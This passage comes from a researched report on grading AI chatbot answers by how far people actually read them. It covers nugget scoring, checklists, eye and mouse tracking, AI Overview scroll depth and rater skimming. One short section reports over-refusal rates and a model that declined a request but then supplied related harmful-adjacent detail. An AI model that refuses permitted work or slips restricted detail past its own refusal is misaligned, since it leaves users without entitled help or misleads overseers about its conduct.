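# Scoring AI answers by how people actually read them

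## How AI answers are graded now

Developers and outside researchers grade the answers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They use the grades to compare models, train new ones and help decide whether a model is safe to release. They usually use full-text grading, which scores an answer as if the reader takes in every sentence. But people often skim, stop early or see only the opening lines on a phone. Reader-weighted grading would count each part of an answer in proportion to the share of readers who reach it.

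A simple example shows how the two approaches differ. Someone asks how many planets the solar system has. One answer opens with "eight", then names the planets and explains why Pluto is no longer counted. Another has the same sentences in reverse order, so "eight" comes at the end. Readers who finish either answer learn the same things, but those who stop after two sentences learn the number only from the first.

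### Helpfulness and harmlessness

An answer is helpful to the extent that it does what the user needed, and harmless to the extent that it avoids enabling or causing harm. Scoring either quality requires a grading rule, and these rules differ between laboratories.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) graded safety as 0 or 1, and any breach of OpenAI's content policy made an answer unsafe. It graded helpfulness from 1 to 4. A bare refusal got 1, general safety education got 2, a partial answer or a useful alternative got 3, and a full, clear and detailed answer got 4. The helpfulness average included only safe answers. Training used finer scales from 0 to 1 and multiplied safety by helpfulness to get the reward, so a severe violation reduced the reward to zero however useful the rest of the answer was.

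Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 reports two rates. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful requests to which the model replied without facilitating the harm. The over-refusal rate is the share of acceptable but sensitive requests that the model declined. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation), Fable 5.1 had a harmless response rate of 94.67% and an over-refusal rate of zero. With the claude.ai system prompt, the rates were 99.53% and 0.34%.

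Fable 5.1 scored lower without the system prompt than recent Claude models had. In the replies behind most of that gap, the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. In one case it declined to name an injection dose but went on to describe how to make an injection safer. Anthropic flagged many such replies for the detail, even though they opened with a refusal. It calls this grading deliberately conservative.

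### Preference votes, AI judges and checklists

Evaluators have three usual ways of arriving at a grade, and they often combine them.

In a preference test, a rater (a person paid or invited to score answers) sees two answers to the same request and picks one. Yuan and colleagues ran such a test on 2,000 requests from ChatGPT users, with three to five raters for each pair, the model names hidden and the two answers in random order. Raters found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and the older model o3 in 32%. Where an answer puts its main point can affect the vote, since a rater who had to search for it may well choose the other answer. But raters sometimes skip text, and the vote records only which answer won, not how much of each the rater read.

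An AI judge is a language model that grades other models' answers by following written instructions. Yuan and colleagues used one to apply their safety and helpfulness scales to about 9,000 requests, with four answers to each. The judge grades the final response, including any part a user would never scroll to. The description of the top helpfulness grade includes the word "clear", and the judge decides whether a badly ordered answer counts as clear.

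A checklist breaks the grade into small yes-or-no decisions. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Tencent, uses checklists to test AI agents that search the web and write reports. Experts wrote 4,014 checklist items for 203 tasks, about 20 per task, and weighted each item between 0 and 1 by its importance to the request. An AI judge passes or fails each item. The score for a task is the total weight of the passed items divided by the total weight of all items. The best judge set-up tested agreed with human experts on 84% of 402 test items, so the judge's decisions on individual items are decent but far from certain.

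Other checklists differ mainly in the scale of the weights. Experts for *Xpertbench* (2026) give each item a weight from 1 to 10. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a benchmark called ResearcherBench with weights of 1 to 3, where only the core findings, 14% of the items, get a 3. In each case the weight stands for importance. An expert could write an item about order, such as "the recommendation comes in the first sentence", and Wang and colleagues have a category for the structure and format that the user requested. But such an item would add one more tick to the list without changing the value of any other item, however far into the report the matching text appears.

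### Nugget scoring, step by step

Nugget scoring is the clearest example of what happens to position. A nugget is one small fact that a good answer should contain. The method dates from the 2003 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), part of a long-running series of shared tests organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024) revived it in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, using language models for much of the work. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and then writes an answer from what it finds. The 2024 test used 301 questions from Bing search logs and limited each answer to 400 words.

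The automatic version has three steps.

1. **Create the nuggets.** The model GPT-4o goes through documents related to the question and keeps updating a list of facts, each at most twelve words long. The list may hold up to 30.
2. **Label each one "vital" or "okay".** A good answer must contain the vital nuggets. Okay nuggets are worth having but not essential. The 20 most important nuggets stay on the list.
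3. **Compare the answer with the list.** GPT-4o marks each nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported by the answer. The match is one of meaning, so the wording may differ.

In a parallel version, NIST's human assessors spent about an hour per question editing a machine-drafted list, and then did the matching themselves.

Several scores follow from the same marks. Under the "strict" ones, partial support earns nothing. The track's main measure was vital strict, the share of vital nuggets with full support. The weighted strict score also brings in the okay nuggets, at half value:

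**Weighted strict = (supported vital nuggets + 0.5 × supported okay nuggets) ÷ (all vital nuggets + 0.5 × all okay nuggets)**

Pradeep and colleagues print the complete marks for one GPT-4o answer to a question about African rulers' role in the triangular slave trade. The automatic list has nine vital and six okay nuggets, and the answer fully supports four of the vital nuggets and two of the okay ones. Okay nuggets count half, so the score is (4 + 1) ÷ (9 + 3), or 5/12. The human assessor worked from a different list, with six vital and twelve okay nuggets, and found full support for one vital nugget and four okay ones. The table gives the resulting scores.

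| Score for the same answer | Automatic nuggets and marks | Human-edited nuggets, human marks |
|---|---|---|
| All strict (every nugget counts 1) | 6/15 = 0.40 | 5/18 = 0.28 |
| Vital strict (only vital nuggets count) | 4/9 = 0.44 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| Weighted strict (vital 1, okay 0.5) | 5/12 = 0.42 | 3/12 = 0.25 |

The formula uses only the importance of each nugget and whether the answer supports it, so the order of the answer's sentences does not affect the score. This answer has thirteen sentences. It mentions the transport of captives to the coast in the second, and does not call the rulers crucial to the trade until the eighth. Both facts match vital nuggets with full support, so each adds 1 to the top of the fraction. The eighth sentence would still add 1 if it came first or last. Any reordering that keeps the sentences intelligible leaves the score at 5/12, provided the judge gives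 the same marks. The answer key lists the nuggets from most to least important, but the formula does not compare that order with the order of the answer.

The same arithmetic favours longer answers. An extra paragraph at the end can earn credit for more nuggets and cannot lose any as long as the earlier marks stand. Pradeep and colleagues found that vital strict scores generally rose with the length of the answer, though scores still varied a good deal among answers of equal length. Wang and colleagues report a similar pattern for their checklist. They also compare two models that wrote about the same amount but scored 6.9 percentage points apart, so length explains only part of the difference in scores.

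The gap between 0.42 and 0.25 for one answer is a reason to doubt the marks, and a fuller analysis of the 2024 data suggests that it is not an isolated case. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic with human-assisted scoring using Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation). On the vital strict score, tau was 0.887 when systems were ranked by their average over many questions, but it averaged 0.490 when they were ranked within single questions. When people edited the nugget list and the model did only the matching, the single-question figure rose to 0.662. The paper concludes that the fully automatic method is inadequate for diagnosing individual answers. Reader-weighted grading would have the same weakness if it used the same marks, because position is a property of an individual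 answer.

The 2025 edition of the track moved to longer questions with several parts. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) kept the vital strict score and added a coverage measure, which counts a part of the question as covered when the answer fully supports at least one of that part's nuggets. They also split each answer into numbered sentences and check whether the cited documents support each one. They then average the results, weighting every sentence equally regardless of its position.

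### Weighting claims by importance

The existing method closest to reader-weighted grading is a set of factuality scores from *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, October 2025). FActScore, a common way to measure factuality, breaks an answer into small claims, checks each against a trusted source and reports the share that hold up. Every claim counts the same, so an answer can score well even if it gets the main point wrong. The paper gives the example of an answer that says the solar system has nine planets but surrounds that claim, the one the user asked for, with many correct background claims.

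Their remedy, VITAL, adds a step in which GPT-4o ranks the claims by their importance to the question, ignoring whether they are true, and labels each one vital, okay or less important. The score then covers only the vital claims. To test VITAL, they collected answers to 6,733 questions and had a model make two altered copies of each answer, one with the key information removed and one with it falsified.

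For questions with a single right answer, falsifying the key fact lowered the ordinary score from 82.6% to 76.6% and the vital-only score from 72.8% to 48.7%. A cruder version flags an answer if any vital claim is unsupported. It flagged 89.5% of the falsified answers, but also 45% of the normal ones. On open-ended requests, such as those for a biography, the vital-only score did little better than the ordinary one. A biography has no single key fact, so the vital label was applied broadly.

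Wanner and colleagues use position as a diagnostic, plotting the running share of correct claims from the start of an answer to its end. In the falsified answers, this share begins near 60% and rises as correct background information accumulates. They say users will pay most attention to the initial answer, but they give no reading data to support this, and none of their scores depends on it. In an appendix, they test weights that decline steadily from one claim to the next, but the claims are ranked by importance, so shuffling the text would not change the weights.

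### Importance and reach

Importance is how much a fact matters to the person who asked, and reach is how many people read it. A fact can be high in one and low in the other. Wanner and colleagues note that the first claim in an answer is often obvious scene-setting, for instance that the title in the question is the title of a song. Its importance is low, but almost everyone who looks at the answer will read it. In the reversed planet answer, "eight" is the most important fact on the page and probably has the lowest reach. Moving a fact to a different place in the answer changes its reach but not its importance.

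A reader's stopping point is the place in an answer where they stop reading for good. The prefix is the text from the start of the answer to that point. The reading curve shows the share of readers who reach each point in the answer.

Suppose ten people open a five-sentence answer. Three stop after the first sentence, three more stop after the third, and four finish. The reading curve is 100% for the first sentence, 70% for the second and third, and 40% for the last two. A fact in the fourth sentence has a reach of 40%, however important it is. The curve is a simplification, since real readers also skip ahead and go back, and someone who goes straight to the last line has not read the sentences before it.

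Full-text grading is equivalent to assuming a flat reading curve at 100%, with every reader finishing the answer. A reader-weighted score would replace that flat line with a measured curve and keep the importance weights. A limited search found no current benchmark for AI answers that weights facts by position, in this way or any other, though one may exist. People who evaluate search engines have long done something similar with lists of results. For the part of the 2025 track in which systems return ranked documents, Upadhyay and colleagues report nDCG, a standard measure that gives a relevant document less credit the further down the list it appears. Their scores for the written answers are not discounted by position.

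## How far people read into an AI answer

A reader-weighted score needs a measured reading curve, but no instrument records one directly, so researchers infer it from gaze, mouse position or scroll depth. Each signal has its own errors, and even a perfect record of gaze would not show how much the reader understood.

### What the instruments record

A laboratory eye tracker uses a camera to estimate where on the screen a person is looking. During reading, the eyes pause on one spot for a fraction of a second, then jump to the next. Each pause is called a fixation. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people as they compared short AI answers. The tracker took 60 measurements a second, and software grouped these into fixations and matched each fixation to the nearest word.

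Even in a laboratory, the recorded gaze position tends to drift up or down, so a fixation can land on the line above or below the one the person is reading. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues corrected for this by moving a fixation back to the previous fixation's line if it fell on a different line but further to the right. This rule suits steady left-to-right reading, but it could also erase the real jumps down the page that skimmers make. Participants never fixated on about half of the words, but this doesn't prove that those words went unread, because people often take in short words at the edge of their vision.

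A webcam tracker estimates gaze from an ordinary camera image, so people can take part from home, but it is less accurate than a good laboratory tracker. In *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026) asked 101 people to look at dots on their own screens while WebGazer, a free and widely used tracker, estimated where they were looking. The estimates were off by 4.5 cm on average just after calibration, and by 6.2 cm after a three-minute game that encouraged people to move their heads. Good laboratory trackers are off by about half a degree, or roughly half a centimetre at a normal viewing distance. Belopolsky and Perdreau founded the company behind a rival tracker, which did better in the same test. But *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026), a study of how people look at images, reports a similar median error for WebGazer of 3.72 degrees, or about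 4 cm.

An error of four centimetres covers several lines of text, so webcam eye tracking can show whether someone is reading the top or the bottom of a long answer, but not which sentence they are reading. WebGazer also appears to place gaze too close to the centre of the screen when people look towards the edges, so averaging over many readers will not remove all of the error.

Any website can log mouse position without a camera. The pointer often follows the eyes when people are reading actively or making a choice, but does so less reliably when they are idle or distracted. It can also stay still while someone reads a whole paragraph, and most phone users have no pointer.

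Scroll depth records how far down the text a person has moved. It sets an upper limit on how much they read, because nobody can read text that never appeared on the screen. It gives little other information, since a person can scroll past a paragraph without reading it. For short answers it may give none. Pew Research Center (2025) found that the typical AI summary in Google's search results in March 2025 was 67 words long, with a range from 7 to 369. A reader may finish a 67-word answer without scrolling.

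### Seeing a fact and taking it in

People can miss facts even in text they have worked on themselves. In *TraceMind*, Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked 62 people to write a public notice, such as an announcement of a club trip, with the help of a chatbot. As soon as they submitted the final draft, participants took a multiple-choice quiz on facts from it, with four options per question. They answered 74% of 1,187 questions correctly, but some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. If everyone who did not know an answer guessed at random, participants recognised about 66% of the facts.

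Mei and colleagues also tried to predict which facts each person would recognise. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen recognised fact above a randomly chosen missed one. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A model that used common browsing data, such as time on screen, scrolling and mouse activity, scored 62. A model that used no behavioural data, only the fact's wording, its position in the draft and a few similar details, scored 65. The full system followed each fact from the chat into the draft, counted revisits and edits, and scored 81. It would have less data on someone who only reads a chatbot's answer, because that person does no editing.

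Better eye tracking would not close this gap. *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements* (2024) describes questions as the only practical way to assess comprehension, and calls prediction from gaze "still in its infancy". *LEXIC* (2026) presented a new prediction method, but its advantage over an older one was not statistically significant when both the reader and the text were new, as they would be for almost every answer from a company's chatbot.

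### Skimming before chatbots

The best-known description of how people skim comes from research on web pages. In 2006 the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen published eye-tracking results from 232 people who had looked at thousands of pages. Their gaze often traced a rough F, moving across the top lines, then a shorter distance across the page lower down, and then down the left side. Nielsen's firm later explained that this pattern is typical of dense text without headings or bullet points, and that people scan well-formatted pages in other ways.

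In experiments published in 2009 and 2011, the psychologists Geoffrey Duggan and Stephen Payne gave people too little time to read a whole text. Readers tended to start a passage and leave it once it stopped giving them enough new information, so they spent more time on the beginnings of passages than on the ends. On this account, where people stop depends on the text as well as the reader, so a reading curve from padded answers would not fit dense ones, even if the same people read both.

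### Gaze and mouse data from chatbot users

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (June 2026), Chang, Gomez and colleagues released IFLLM, a dataset of how people read chatbot answers. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each worker picked a topic from a list of Wikipedia titles, chosen to be familiar but not well known, and asked a chatbot at least three questions about it. Before asking the next question, the worker had to rate a single answer or compare two shown side by side. Long answers scrolled inside their own boxes. About every 0.1 seconds, the study website recorded the mouse position and WebGazer's estimate of where the worker was looking, along with the text character at each of those points.

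After filtering, the dataset covers 1,336 tasks from 59 workers, 641 with single answers and 695 with pairs. These counts are not quite consistent, because the paper gives the same total for the 83 workers who originally took part but also reports that filtering removed 9.4% of tasks. In places it also calls the tasks "questions".

Chang and colleagues flagged 39 workers who had too little gaze data inside the answer boxes or had viewed too few of the characters, then checked the summaries workers had to write and removed 24 people. This is a sensible way to catch careless work and bad webcams, but it also removes people who barely look at answers, as some ordinary chatbot users do. The remaining workers also knew they had to judge and summarise what they read, and had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic, so they probably read more than most users do.

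On average, workers gave more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest, but this varied with length. With long answers, they spent more time near the beginning and moved down slowly. With short answers, they reached the end quickly, reread earlier text, and gave a large share of their attention to the end.

Layout also affected reading time and gaze. Workers finished a single answer sooner than either of two answers shown together, and read the left answer of a pair faster than the right. Their gaze concentrated on the opening words of the right answer and around the top middle of the left one. The webcam may account for some of that difference, because WebGazer's estimates tend to drift towards the centre of the screen, near where the right answer begins, while the left answer begins near the edge. Workers could also do several topics in a row without recalibrating, which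 gave the errors time to grow.

Few people read like the average. Ten randomly chosen recordings showed a lot of movement back and forth and differed sharply from one another. Chang and colleagues sorted the recordings into groups and found people who read to the end at a steady rate, people who read up to a point and then went back, and, despite the filter, people who barely read the answer at all.

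### What reading behaviour adds to training

Chang and colleagues collected these recordings mainly to improve training. A reward model predicts which of two answers a person will prefer, and developers use its predictions to train chatbots. Most reward models use only the text, but Chang and colleagues also gave theirs data on reading behaviour, such as how long a worker looked at each answer and the furthest character they reached.

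They then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. The method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to produce the other. An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, compared answers from before and after this training on 300 questions per model and scored each answer from 1 to 10. The last column of the table shows the average rise in that score.

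| Data behind the predictions | Preferences predicted correctly | Gain after training, in points on the 1–10 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the rise from 55% to 64% is substantial. It may be somewhat inflated, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measurements using all of the data, including the comparisons they later tested the predictions on. A version that kept every measurement didn't have this advantage and was right 61% of the time.

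Mouse and gaze data together gave the best predictions, but mouse data alone gave the largest training gain. Adding gaze cut that gain almost in half, and Chang and colleagues suspect that the system learned some of the noise in the gaze data. The mouse-only gain of 0.35 points is about three times the text-only gain, but it is small on a scale from 1 to 10. With mouse data alone, the judge preferred the newly trained model's answer in 54% of cases and the earlier model's in 42%, with the rest tied. Human workers also favoured training with reading data, but they checked only 30 questions and tested the version with both mouse and gaze data.

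Time spent on an answer is hard to interpret by itself. Chang and colleagues found that workers tended to spend longer on answers they liked, while Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found in a laboratory study that people spent longer per word on the rejected answers. Both findings can be true because the first measures total time and the second measures time per word. People may read more of a good answer and find a bad one harder to read.

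The reward model uses reading behaviour as a clue to which answer a worker liked, and the AI judge then grades whole answers as usual, so none of this tests reader-weighted grading.

### How far people scroll in AI Overviews

The most direct figures on reading depth come from search, where Google often shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its results. In spring 2025, the search-marketing newsletter Growth Memo and the researcher Eric van Buskirk observed people using these summaries for *The first-ever UX Study of Google's AI Overviews*. About 70 people in the United States each did eight searches, describing what they were doing while software recorded their screens. Six of the searches produced an AI Overview, for about 400 encounters in all, though the detailed methodology lists 69 people and about 350 usable observations.

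Google at first showed only the top of a longer Overview, and 88% of users clicked "show more" to open the rest. Most then did not go far. The median scroll depth was 30%, where 0% means that the person never scrolled inside the box and 100% means that they reached the bottom at least once. Average depth varied with the task:

| Type of search | Average scroll depth |
|---|---|
| How-to (waterproofing boots) | 54% |
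| Health (artificial sweeteners) | 52% |
| Money (such as selling gift cards) | 46% |
| Timing (the best month to buy a car) | 41% |
| Promo codes for car rental | 34% |

Growth Memo also reports an overall average depth of 75%, which cannot be right as stated because the median is 30%. With that median, at least half of the encounters have a depth of 30% or less, and the rest cannot exceed 100%, so the average can be at most (30 + 100) ÷ 2, or 65%. The newsletter attributes the gap between average and median to a few outliers, and its author, replying to a reader, cited the same gap as a sign of how much behaviour varied. Neither outliers nor varied behaviour can raise the average above 65%.

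The averages by task support the same conclusion. The overall average must lie between the lowest and highest of them, 34% and 54%. If the five task types count equally, it is about 45%, which is compatible with a median of 30%. The median may well be sound, but an impossible number among the main results is a reason to treat the others with care. A median of 30% is also slightly odd, since the methodology says that the analysts coded depth in steps of 25. But it also mentions an entry of 80, so they evidently did not always keep to those steps.

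Other features of the study push its figures in different directions. The analysts logged only items that held a person's attention for about five seconds or more. This excluded people who glanced at an Overview and left, so the people counted probably scrolled further than users as a whole. Talking aloud also slows people down, by 5 to 10 seconds according to the methodology. However, someone who read everything visible without scrolling counts as 0%. The trade press still reported the result as one about reading, as in Goodwin's headline, *Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews*, although Goodwin cautions that the sample is small.

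Two search-marketing firms sponsored the study. One sells links meant to raise a site's ranking, and the other helps companies get mentioned in AI answers. Both benefit commercially if people believe that only the top of an AI Overview matters. The sponsorship does not make the figures wrong, but nobody appears to have repeated the measurement independently. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) have since tracked people's eyes in a laboratory as they viewed search pages with AI answers.

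Van Buskirk followed up with much larger but less detailed data. Search Engine Journal's *846,000 Google Searches Reveal How AI Overviews Are Changing User Behavior* (2026) draws on anonymous browsing records from users of a search-marketing tool. When a search for information produced an AI Overview, 92% of people were still active on the results page after 3 seconds, 56% after 15 and 45% after 21. Without an Overview, 22% were still active after 21 seconds. These figures cover the whole page, including the ordinary links, so they do not show how long anyone spent on the AI answer.

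At an assumed four words a second, a 67-word summary takes about 17 seconds to read. Only about half of the people in those searches were still active on the page by then, so at most about half could have read such a summary word for word, and some of them were surely reading other results. In the same records, 59% of people on pages with an AI Overview scrolled back up at some point, and for the typical person who did, nearly half of all scrolling was upward.

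### What a reading curve can rest on today

Scroll data can determine a few features of a curve. A median depth of 30% means that the curve falls to 50% about 30% of the way down. The average depth equals the area under the curve, which is the share of the text that the average person reaches. That area is 54% for the how-to search and 34% for promo codes. Both figures count text that people scrolled to, which is more than they read.

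Very different reading patterns can produce the same average reading depth. If everyone stops halfway through an answer, the average depth is 50%. It is also 50% if half the readers leave immediately and the other half finish. A warning in the last sentence reaches nobody in the first case and half the readers in the second. The two cases would lead to very different grades, but an evaluator who has only the average cannot tell them apart.

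IFLLM's public data include the furthest character each worker looked at, so anyone could plot the share of workers who reached each point in an answer. Chang and colleagues use that measurement only to predict preferences. Webcam error could distort the plot, because a single estimate a few lines too low makes a worker appear to have read further. The plot would also describe paid workers who had to judge the answers, and would exclude those who looked at the answers least.

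The reading curve shows the share of people who reach each point in an answer, so the finding that early text gets a larger share of looking time cannot replace it. If every reader studies the first paragraph closely and then reads quickly to the end, the first paragraph gets most of the looking time, but the curve stays at 100%.

A single curve also wouldn't fit all answers. Depth varied with the type of search in Growth Memo's study, and reading patterns varied with length and layout in IFLLM. Workers who read further into an answer were more likely to prefer it, and people who scrolled further into an AI Overview were more likely to say they trusted it. Reading further might improve people's opinion of an answer, or a good answer might keep them reading. If people keep reading because an answer is good, a better model will produce a flatter curve, and a curve measured on an older model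 will give too little weight to the later parts of the better model's answers.

None of these studies reports the share of people who reach each sentence of a chatbot answer in everyday use. A chatbot company could record the lowest line that appeared on each user's screen, and ask a few users afterwards what was in the answer. Until someone publishes such data, an evaluator has to assume how quickly that share falls through the answer, and should check whether the ranking of the answers changes if it falls faster or more slowly.

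## How raters and AI judges read what they grade

A preference score may already depend on where facts appear in an answer. The score counts as a grade of the full text because each rater receives two complete answers. But if raters skip the endings, a fact near the end of an answer affects fewer votes than the same fact near the start.

### What raters skip

In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (November 2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues recorded how people read while they chose the more helpful of two AI answers. Their PreferRead dataset covers 1,000 pairs of answers from a public collection Anthropic built to train a helpful and harmless assistant. Three raters judged each pair. The 300 participants, all native English speakers, came from Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and each judged ten pairs for $3. The answers averaged about 136 words, and the researchers left out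 the longest tenth of the items.

The request and both answers appeared as blurred text. Participants moved the mouse over the text to reveal the words, and the software logged where the pointer went and how long it stayed. A word counted as read if the pointer rested on it for at least 0.16 seconds. Tracking the pointer is more precise than tracking the eyes with a webcam, which can be off by several lines.

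Raters rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more as it went on. This pattern was stronger in the answers they rejected, where they skipped 21.71 words on average, compared with 15.63 in the answers they chose. The workers in IFLLM also spent more time near the beginning of long answers. De Langis and colleagues suspect that raters often recognise the worse answer early and then read less of it. Skipping could also affect the choice, since a rater who skips a useful final paragraph has less reason to choose that answer.

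Mean word coverage, the share of an answer's words that counted as read, was 0.55. Raters did not necessarily ignore the other 45%, because short words rarely register, as with eye tracking. Coverage of the request was only 0.59, although raters need to know what the user asked. The figures for skipped words must use a narrower definition, because counting every word without a registered pause as skipped would give an average of about 61 words per answer, roughly three times the reported numbers.

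The blur probably changed how people read. They could not glance ahead to see whether the last paragraph was worth reading, and every extra line took effort with the mouse. Seven of 68 surveyed people who had tried the interface complained that it slowed them down. Other features of the study encouraged more reading than usual. The instructions asked participants to read both answers carefully, and the researchers discarded the 1.9% of trials in which someone had read less than a tenth of the words. The drop towards the end is therefore good evidence that raters skip endings, but the size of the drop may be different in ordinary rating work.

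Raters who disagreed had read about as much as raters who agreed. Their mean coverage was 0.57, compared with 0.58 for those who agreed, and the difference was not statistically significant. De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm the quality of the votes. But agreement is a weak test of quality, because if all three raters stop before a false statement in the last line, they can all miss it and still agree. Overall agreement was also modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

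Re-reading distinguished raters who agreed from raters who disagreed better than coverage did. Raters who agreed were more likely to have re-read something, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers. In 54% of trials, raters returned to a part of the screen they had already left. They went back to the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of cases and to the rejected one in 25.4%, so the chosen answer's later sentences more often got another chance to affect the decision.

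Raters pay the least attention to the end of an answer, which matters more if errors are more common there. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) cites two studies that found more factual errors in the later parts of a model's answers. It also cites one in which longer descriptions did not contain more invented details, so the pattern may not hold for every kind of answer.

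### Whether gaze tracks preference

Eye trackers can record how raters read without blurring the text. For their OASST-ETC dataset, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used 360 requests with two answers each. Participants read and rated one answer, then the other, and then picked the better one. For each word, the recordings give the length of the first look and the total looking time.

People spent slightly more time per word on rejected answers, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. The difference was 0.26 for answers on which the participants were unanimous. The labels "preferred" and "rejected" came from the people who rated the answers for the original collection, not from the laboratory participants, so the result describes how people read answers that others had rejected.

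He, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a similar dataset, called GREAT, for *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*. They tracked the eyes of 38 students reading from a pool of 39 AI-written texts. Each student read 15 pairs and rated their preference within each pair on a five-point scale. After data cleaning, 487 pair readings remained. The team measured the total time a student's eyes were still, the looking time per pixel of text and the number of backward eye movements.

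Together these measures explained about 10% of the variation in the quality labels that came with the texts. The predictability of the wording explained 6%, and combining it with gaze explained 12%. He and colleagues then trained a small model to predict which text a student had strongly preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the model was right 60.1% of the time without gaze data and 63.9% with the best combination of gaze measures. They tried four combinations, and the best one only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the evidence for an improvement is weak.

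The two studies also found opposite relationships between reading time and quality. People spent more time per pixel on better texts in GREAT, but less time per word on better answers in OASST-ETC. In the GREAT study, He and colleagues had predicted that people would read better texts faster. They found the opposite but describe the prediction as supported. Gaze seems to carry some information about preference, but a long look does not reliably indicate approval.

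Neither dataset can show how far raters read into a long answer. The texts averaged about 60 words and fitted on one screen, so readers had little text to skip at the end. Students in GREAT spent about 21 seconds on each text, and their eyes often moved back even in texts this short. The software classed 48 of the average 109 eye movements per text as backward.

### The same words, shown in two ways

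Chatbots normally stream an answer, displaying it piece by piece as the model writes it. In *Worth the Wait?* (November 2026), Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that raters judge an answer much more harshly when it appears all at once.

Their main evidence comes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare chatbots. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor can vote for one or call them equal. In March 2026, the site began storing first answers and reusing some of them to save money. The site handled each of the two answers as follows.

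1. The site drew a random number.
2. Depending on the number, it either asked the model for a new answer or looked for one that the same model had recently given to the same request.
3. If it found one, it replayed the stored text. Otherwise, it asked the model for a new answer.

The designers wanted replays to look like normal streaming, but a software fault cut the pauses short. The median replay finished in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for the median new answer to the same set of requests. Chance therefore decided whether a visitor watched the answer unfold or saw it appear almost instantly, so the fault turned a cost-saving measure into an experiment.

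The comparison is valid only if the replayed answers resembled the new ones. Chen and colleagues checked this within each combination of model and request. Replayed answers were 1.3% longer, and the visitors who saw them did not differ measurably in experience or in the time of day they visited. Among 1,005 votes that picked a winner, replaying an answer lowered its probability of winning by 25.8 percentage points. The standard error was 4.4 points, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

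A separate comparison eliminates differences in wording by using 265 stored texts that received decisive votes both when they streamed and when they appeared all at once. These texts won 57% of those votes when they streamed and 29% when they appeared at once. This comparison was not fully randomised, because each text had to stream for one visitor before the site could replay it for another. However, the typical gap was under an hour, and the result agrees with the randomised one.

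Visitors could attach labels to their votes. They were 23.2 points less likely to call the replay complete, 12.2 points more likely to call it superficial and 7.0 points more likely to call it incorrect. The text was identical, so visitors could not have been basing the label "complete" only on what it contained.

One possible explanation is that streaming text limits how fast people can read, while a finished block makes skimming easier. Someone who skims an answer may well find it incomplete because they missed parts of it. Another possible explanation is that people tend to value work more when they can see it happening, so an instant answer may look like a stock reply even to someone who reads every word.

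The data do not show which explanation is right, because the site logged votes and labels but not how people read. The penalty was larger for pairs of long answers (48.1 points) than for pairs of short ones (19.1 points), as one would expect if people skim long blocks more. But these estimates are imprecise, and a more direct test found no clear link between the penalty and an answer's expected length. Streamed answers that took longer than usual did not win more often, which fits both explanations. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which everyone sees the same text at the same pace, but half the readers are told that software sets the pace. If knowing this shrinks the effect, perceived effort is the more likely cause.

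The study drew on a narrow range of requests. The site could replay answers only for repeated requests, and the ten most common requests accounted for 62% of the answers it could have replayed. Many of these requests were short questions, such as what the capital of France is. Even so, the votes depended on more than the text. Evaluators who show raters two finished answers may get different results from those who stream them, and most chatbot users see streamed text.

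### Early and late errors in front of an AI judge

An AI judge receives the whole answer and is under no time pressure, but few researchers have tested whether it penalises early and late errors equally.

Most research on "position bias" in AI judges concerns the order of two candidate answers. Researchers show a judge answers A and B, swap them, and check whether it picks the same slot again, which would mean it now prefers the other answer. A judge choosing at random would do this for half of the pairs. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the rate ranged from 24% to 53% across four judges. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports 78.7% for GPT-4o mini on one set of long texts. Evaluators can reduce this problem by running each comparison in both orders, but this doesn't help when a judge overlooks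 the middle of every answer, because swapping two answers doesn't rearrange the text within them.

The most direct test of how an error's position in an answer affects its detection is in *Long-form RewardBench* (2026). Huang, He and colleagues placed a single factual or safety error at different points in answers of different lengths and checked how well graders detected it. They tested both generative judges, which write out a score or a choice as a chatbot would, and classifiers, which are models with an added component that turns an answer directly into a number.

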